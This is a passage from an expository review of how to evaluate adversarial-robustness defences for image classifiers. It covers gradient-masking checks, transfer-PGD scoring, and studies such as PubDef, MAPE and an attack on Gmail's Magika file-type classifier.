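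### Warning signs

An attacker with full access to a pipeline can do everything that one with less access can, so attacks that use more information should succeed more often. Carlini and colleagues derive several checks from this. Transfer and query attacks should both do worse than gradient attacks on the full defence, and the gradient attack should rarely fail on an image where a query attack succeeds. If a transfer or query attack does better, the gradient attack probably needs fixing.

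PGD is usually stronger than a version that estimates gradients from queries. Boytsov and colleagues checked this on adversarially trained networks without the denoiser. On a ResNet-18, PGD left 42% accuracy and the query-based version left 53%. With the denoiser in front of an ordinary ResNet-18, PGD left 88% and the query-based version left 5%.

Query attacks can miss gradient masking if the defence is also random. Carlini and colleagues named random models as the most common kind on which these attacks fail, and the ensembles with denoisers are an example. AutoAttack's setting for random defences adds to the problem by running only gradient attacks and leaving out Square, a query attack, so Boytsov and colleagues had to add Square themselves.

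Accuracy that stays high at very large budgets is another sign that the direct attack is failing. Accuracy should fall to chance or below at a budget of 0.5, and to 0% when the budget is unlimited. The pipelines with denoisers did not reach 0% even at a budget of 1, which covers the whole range of pixel values. Hyperprior stayed near 78% at 16/255.

The opposite result, in which the defence fails at large budgets, is weaker evidence. *Keep It Real* treats such failure as evidence that a compressor's robustness at small budgets is genuine. "Ensemble everything everywhere" had seemed to pass a similar test, because attacks without a budget produced images with recognisable features of the target class, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 still fell from about 62% to 11%.

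*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that a truly robust model should not lose much accuracy when switching to a stronger attack. A large drop does not by itself prove masking, since the first attack may have used too few steps.

Evaluators can also test the attack on a model they know is breakable. Using a method proposed by Zimmermann and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues replaced the last layer of the defended network and retrained it so that every test image had an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find all of these examples. The attack from the defence's original evaluation found only 60%, which showed it was too weak to support the published robustness figures.

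### What the guidelines recommend

Carlini and colleagues suggest using adversarially trained networks as sources for transfer attacks, in addition to the undefended baseline, or attacking several networks at once. The attacker should perturb the images until the source model is confident in the wrong label.

Croce and colleagues extend this advice to defences that optimise something for each input:

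- Transfer attacks from the underlying classifier and from other models, and include perturbations that raised the loss without fooling the source.
- Check with several query attacks, including one that sees only labels, that the defence is more robust than the classifier alone.
- Run strong gradient attacks such as APGD through the full defence, with several losses and restarts.
- If the gradients fail, try BPDA with different stand-ins.
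- If the defence is random, use EOT or fix the random values at each attack step.
- Design an attack for the particular defence, and expect it to beat attacks that ignore the defence.

They had followed the first recommendation themselves with SODEF. Their most effective attack differed between defences, so no single item on the list could have replaced the others. Carlini and colleagues likewise warn that a defence can pass every check on their own list and still be completely ineffective.

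### Counting the worst result for each image

Carlini and colleagues, like Goodfellow, recommend counting an image as broken if any attack fools the pipeline on it. This matters most when gradient masking varies between images, because the direct attack may work on images where the gradient is good and the transferred attack may work on the others.

Suppose a direct attack breaks 500 of 1,000 images and transfer-PGD breaks 600, including 400 that the direct attack also breaks. Together the two attacks break 700 images, leaving 30% accuracy, compared with 40% under transfer-PGD alone.

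If one attack already succeeds on almost every image, combining it with another lowers accuracy only slightly. Zhang and colleagues' best PGD and APGD attacks left 11.3% and 13.8% accuracy, and taking the worse result for each image left 10.9%.

Every attack in the pool must stay within the same budget, measured from the clean image. In the first version of their evaluation, Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's budget from the previous attack's output, so after k attacks a perturbation could reach k × 8/255. They corrected the results, saved the final images and checked them with a separate program.

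With a random pipeline, keeping the worst of several single-draw results inflates the error rate, just as any-draw scoring does. A safer method is to choose the most damaging attack for each image using one set of draws, then measure accuracy on new draws.

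## In what senses transfer-PGD can understate a defence

A correctly scored transfer-PGD result cannot understate a pipeline's worst-case robust accuracy, because every allowed image that fools the pipeline F is a real failure. Scoring mistakes, such as counting clean errors or repeated random draws as attack successes, can make the result too low. But even a correctly scored result can understate how well F resists attackers who lack its weights, how well it does at smaller budgets, or how well the preprocessor g could work in front of a better-suited classifier.

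### Attackers without the weights

Transfer-PGD gives the attacker the exact weights of the base classifier f. An attacker who uploads images to a commercial service often doesn't have those weights and must build the attack on another network.

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2024) designed *PubDef* for this situation. Their attacker can download and attack any public model trained for the same task, but does not know the target's weights or training data, cannot train a network, and cannot send the many queries that a query attack needs. PubDef is a classifier, not a preprocessor. It is trained on clean images and on PGD images built in advance on three or four public networks, chosen because each had a different kind of training.

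They then tested it with 264 attacks, pairing 24 public networks with 11 attack methods, and reported the accuracy under the most successful pair. On ImageNet the results were:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained network | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | about 62% |

PGD with enough steps reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0% when the attacker had its weights. If an evaluator put a weak filter in front of a PubDef network and ran transfer-PGD, the pipeline could also score close to 0%, because the attack would use the weights that PubDef needs to keep secret. That score would be a fair estimate of the pipeline's worst-case robustness, but would greatly understate its protection against an attacker who has only public models.

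Transfer-PGD can also fail to measure protection against attackers who query the system. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries of the Square attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.2% and PubDef's to 8.8%. Sitawarin and colleagues repeated the test with an existing defence, a very simple preprocessor that adds random noise to each input. The stronger of two noise settings raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack to 66.2% and PubDef's to 79.8%, and lowered the clean accuracy of each by about 7 points. Noise can disrupt an attack that compares the system's outputs across many queries and still leave a finished transfer-PGD image effective. A longer query attack might average out the noise, so these figures apply only to attackers with about 1,000 queries.

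### When the exact weights are no advantage

When a classifier is protected by a trained denoiser, an attack built on that exact classifier may be weaker than one built on another network, although it would be expected to be stronger. In *MAPE*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a denoiser trained on attacks from ten families of networks, to prepare it for attackers who use unfamiliar networks. They compared it with the guided denoiser and with LDT, a learned image transformation, all in front of a ResNet-34.

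The table gives accuracies on Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, under UPGD, a variant of PGD, with 50 steps and a budget of 8/255. The first row corresponds to transfer-PGD, since the attacker has the exact ResNet-34 and ignores the preprocessor.

| Attack built on | No defence | Guided denoiser | LDT | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact ResNet-34 | 0.01% | 67.12% | 69.45% | 70.14% |
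| A ShuffleNet | 1.18% | 62.08% | 62.21% | 68.80% |
| A ResNet-V2-50 | 2.93% | 68.63% | 66.08% | 71.80% |
| A vision transformer | 34.06% | 62.31% | 62.65% | 65.88% |
| The attacker's own copy of the classifier and defence | 2.03% | 38.77% | 46.87% | 55.89% |
| The exact classifier and defence | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The vision transformer's images were by far the weakest against the undefended network, but with each of the three preprocessors in place, they caused more errors than images built on the exact classifier. A likely reason is that all three preprocessors were trained on attacks from convolutional networks, so the transformer's perturbations were less like those in their training data.

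The fifth row is the most important for judging protection against outsiders. This attacker knows the design of the whole system and has similar training data but lacks the real weights, so it trains a copy. Against the guided denoiser, an attack built on the copy left accuracy at 38.77%, 28 points lower than an attack built on the exact classifier did. Transfer-PGD therefore overstated these three defences even against some attackers without any of the real weights. It understates protection against outsiders only if the exact weights of f make the attack stronger, as they do with PubDef.

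### Processing that the attacker does not know about

Most deployed image classifiers resize and crop each picture before labelling it. This step changes an attacked image, even though it isn't installed as a defence. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo et al., 2023) reports that earlier studies often fed attacked images straight into the target network or only resized them. The paper's benchmark, TA-Bench, restores each network's usual processing and assumes that the attacker knows nothing about it. For a ResNet-50, this processing resizes the image to 256 × 256 pixels and crops it to the central 224 × 224.

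Li and colleagues tested 5,000 ImageNet images that all ten of their target networks classified correctly. The attack was PGD without a random start, built on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255. Restoring the usual processing raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, removing about one error in eight. They saw the same pattern with other surrogates and other attacks.

An evaluator who leaves out the resizing step will slightly understate the deployed system's protection. The choice of attack mattered far more. With the usual processing in place, the best combination of techniques in the benchmark left an average accuracy of 42.42%, although this figure covers ten surrogates, not only the ResNet-50. The small gain from resizing also depends on the attacker not knowing about the processing, since an attacker who does can include it in the attack.

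Unknown processing had a larger effect in a study of Gmail's malware filter. The filter uses a network called Magika to identify a file's type and choose a suitable scanner, so a mistake can send malware to a scanner that is not designed to detect it. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika by changing a few bytes in a file. Google had published the network, and the copy in Gmail had the same weights, so they could attack the exact classifier. They succeeded on about 90% of files. They then tested how well attacks would transfer to a private version:

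- Against a network retrained from a different random start, an attack built on one surrogate succeeded 35% of the time with ten bytes changed.
- Magika reads only certain parts of each file. If the private network read different parts from the surrogate, attacks built on a single surrogate transferred much less well than they did without the mismatch.
- When the attacker combined many surrogates, up to 4,096 of them, success rose above 90% despite the mismatch.

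A test that gives the attacker the target's exact weights and data processing understates the protection against an attacker who knows neither and has only one surrogate. The results also show how that protection depends on the attacker's resources. Training thousands of networks takes a lot of compute, but it doesn't require the target's weights or the exact details of its processing.

### Damage at large budgets

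Studies of transfer between networks often use a budget of 16/255. Wang and colleagues argue that a perturbation this large can spoil the content of a picture, so that many networks misclassify it even if they share no particular weakness. They illustrated the problem with four ordinary classifiers and no preprocessor. The table gives the success rates of PGD at 16/255:

| Attack built on | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B | Average transfer |
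|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-B | 79.0% | 68.0% | 71.4% | 95.6% | 78.5% |

The first average leaves out the ResNet-50 because the attacker built the images on it. The second average covers all four, because the ordinary Swin-B is a different network from the adversarially trained one.

Both attacks had the same budget, but the one built on the ResNet-50 hardly transferred, so changing each pixel by up to 16/255 is not enough by itself to make these networks fail. The pattern of the changes also matters. In the study's sensitivity maps, adversarially trained classifiers respond mainly to the regions that contain the object, so an attack on one of them will probably alter the object's visible features. If the attack also succeeds against ordinary classifiers, this may be because it damaged those features or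 because ordinary classifiers share a weakness with the adversarially trained one. The success rate is consistent with either explanation.

A targeted attack offers a partial check, since general damage rarely pushes a network towards one chosen label. With a budget of 16/255, attacks built on the ResNet-50 using OPS, the method designed to transfer, caused some error on 71.9% of images on average but produced the chosen label on only 11.7%. This suggests that much of the untargeted success came from general damage, although part of the drop arises because targeted attacks are harder in any case.

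For a preprocessor defence, the danger is that a reader takes a poor result at 16/255 as evidence about smaller budgets. Using PGDTransfer, their attack through a surrogate purifier, Wang and colleagues measured how quickly success rates grow with the budget:

| Purifier | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContrastDiff | 58.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| DiffPure | 63.6% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| JPEG | 82.2% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
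| SSNI | 91.2% | 99.6% | 100.0% |

At 16/255, all of these purifiers have 0% robust accuracy. An evaluator who tested only that budget would miss both the robustness that remains at 4/255 and the differences between the purifiers.

Transfer-PGD can also understate a defence's advantage when it is run only at a small budget. Liu and colleagues attacked MAPE and LDT on CIFAR-10 with adversarial images built on a ShuffleNet. MAPE's average accuracy was about 3% higher than LDT's at a budget of 4/255, but more than twice as high at 24/255. MAPE had trained on budgets between 4/255 and 12/255, and its accuracy began to fall sharply only above 16/255. Testing at several budgets therefore gives a much better picture of a defence than testing at one.

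Evaluators can measure general damage by adding random noise of the same size and counting how many predicted labels change. Random noise does not reproduce damage aimed at the object itself, so evaluators also need people to label a sample of the attacked images. If people can still name the object, the errors count against F at that budget, whatever caused them.

### Classifiers that never saw preprocessed images

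A transfer-PGD score applies to one combination of a preprocessor g and a classifier. Evaluators often put g in front of a classifier trained only on ordinary images, and that classifier may do badly on g's output even without an attack.

The four-pixel classifier shows how this can hide a useful preprocessor. Suppose g averages pixels 1 and 2, averages pixels 3 and 4, and then darkens all four by 0.1. The darkening lowers every score by 0.4, so the clean image falls from 0.3 to −0.1 and the pipeline gets it wrong. Retraining could correct this by changing the constant in the classifier's formula from −1.7 to −1.3. The gradient stays the same, so transfer-PGD builds the same image on either classifier. With a budget of 0.05, the pipeline's scores are:

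| Image entering the pipeline | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Transfer-PGD | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Every pixel lowered by 0.05, the worst case | −0.3 | 0.1 |

With the original classifier, the pipeline has 0% accuracy under transfer-PGD on this image, so g looks worthless. The 0% is correct for that pipeline, but it doesn't apply once the classifier is retrained, because no allowed perturbation can then fool the pipeline. Without a preprocessor, the original classifier fails under PGD at this budget, with a score of −0.1, so adding g and retraining would be an improvement.

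Real preprocessors cause similar errors. In the purifier tests by Wang and colleagues, the mean-filter pipeline misclassified 31.4% of images under transfer-PGD and 13.0% without an attack. A ResNet-50 trained on filtered images might avoid some of the errors on unattacked images, but the study did not test one.

A trained denoiser can also suit one classifier better than another. Liu and colleagues moved the guided denoiser from the ResNet-34 to a VGG-19, another convolutional network, without retraining either part. On clean Mini-ImageNet images, accuracy fell from 70.33% for the VGG-19 alone to 62.83% with the denoiser. UPGD built on a ShuffleNet lowered the accuracy with the denoiser to 56.36%, so the mismatch caused more than half of the total drop. With MAPE in front of the same VGG-19, clean accuracy was 69.27%, so a preprocessor need not cause a large loss in a classifier that has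 never seen its output.

The defence that Nasr and colleagues developed for Gmail cannot work without an adapted classifier. It scrambles each input with a secret key before the network reads it. A network trained on ordinary files would probably fail to recognise scrambled ones, so they trained a new network on scrambled data. They kept the scrambling light because heavier scrambling considerably reduced accuracy. In their tests, even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. An evaluator who had put the same scrambling in front of the original Magika classifier would have measured mostly the errors of a network that had not been trained on scrambled files.

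Retraining the classifier does not always make the defended system more robust. Gao and colleagues found that it made attacks on the BaRT defence more successful. A low transfer-PGD score for an unadapted classifier is therefore no evidence that an adapted one would do better under attack. To find out, the evaluator has to retrain the classifier and then repeat both the transferred and the direct attack.

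### How far to rely on secrecy

Any figure for accuracy against outsiders assumes that the weights stay secret, but this assumption can fail. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can reverse-engineer a model that runs on users' devices, and that a determined attacker with enough money could collect training data and build a private surrogate. In Gmail's case, the weights were public from the start. Wang and colleagues add that a private defence may resemble a public one so closely that an attack on the public one also works on the private one.

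The problem is worse for many preprocessor defences, because their designers recommend adding them to an existing classifier. If that classifier is a popular public checkpoint, an outsider already has f and needs no secret information to run transfer-PGD. The PubDef threat model excludes this case by assuming the target is not among the public models.

The opposing argument is that many attackers never gain access to the system's internals. Sitawarin and colleagues regard full access to a deployed model as unrealistic and note that defending against it reduces accuracy. In their comparison, the adversarially trained networks lost 11 to 18 points of clean accuracy, while PubDef lost at most about 5. Slides by Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues present secrecy as one of several layers of defence: secret weights block direct attacks, monitoring and randomness hinder repeated queries, and PubDef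 handles the transferred attacks that remain. Nasr and colleagues take a similar view of Gmail, where they aimed to make the network hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the filter.

This reply is persuasive for a company that trains its own classifier, runs it on its own servers and limits queries. It is weak when users can download the model or when the preprocessor sits in front of a public checkpoint. An outsider could carry out transfer-PGD in those cases, so its score does not understate protection against outsiders.

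What the defender keeps secret also matters. Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key as long as everything else can become public. The Gmail defence follows this more closely than PubDef, because its training method can be public. But its network works only with the key it trained on, so replacing a leaked key means training a new network, which is possible but slower than changing a password. PubDef has no separate key, and its weights are the secret.

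### How recent papers word the claim

Liu and colleagues use their paper's full title to limit their main claim for MAPE to defence against transferable attacks. The abstract reports average accuracies of more than 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 71.5% on Mini-ImageNet in a "black-box attack scenario". They also report that a direct attack left 0.12% accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, and they call such failures "a common problem associated with black-box defense methods".

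The paper's wording is less careful elsewhere. The abstract omits the 0.12%, and a later passage describes strong robustness against "powerful adversarial attacks", although the tests used only images transferred from a ShuffleNet. The term "gray-box" may also mislead readers, because here it means an attacker who trains a copy of the classifier and the defence, whereas Guo and colleagues used it for an attacker who has the exact classifier.

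Nasr and colleagues conclude only that an attacker gains no advantage from the published version of Magika once the private version uses their defence. They warn that attacks from unrelated models might still transfer and that an attacker with full access could succeed. Sitawarin and colleagues name their threat model in the title and abstract, but they don't report until the discussion that PGD with PubDef's own weights reduces its accuracy to 0%.
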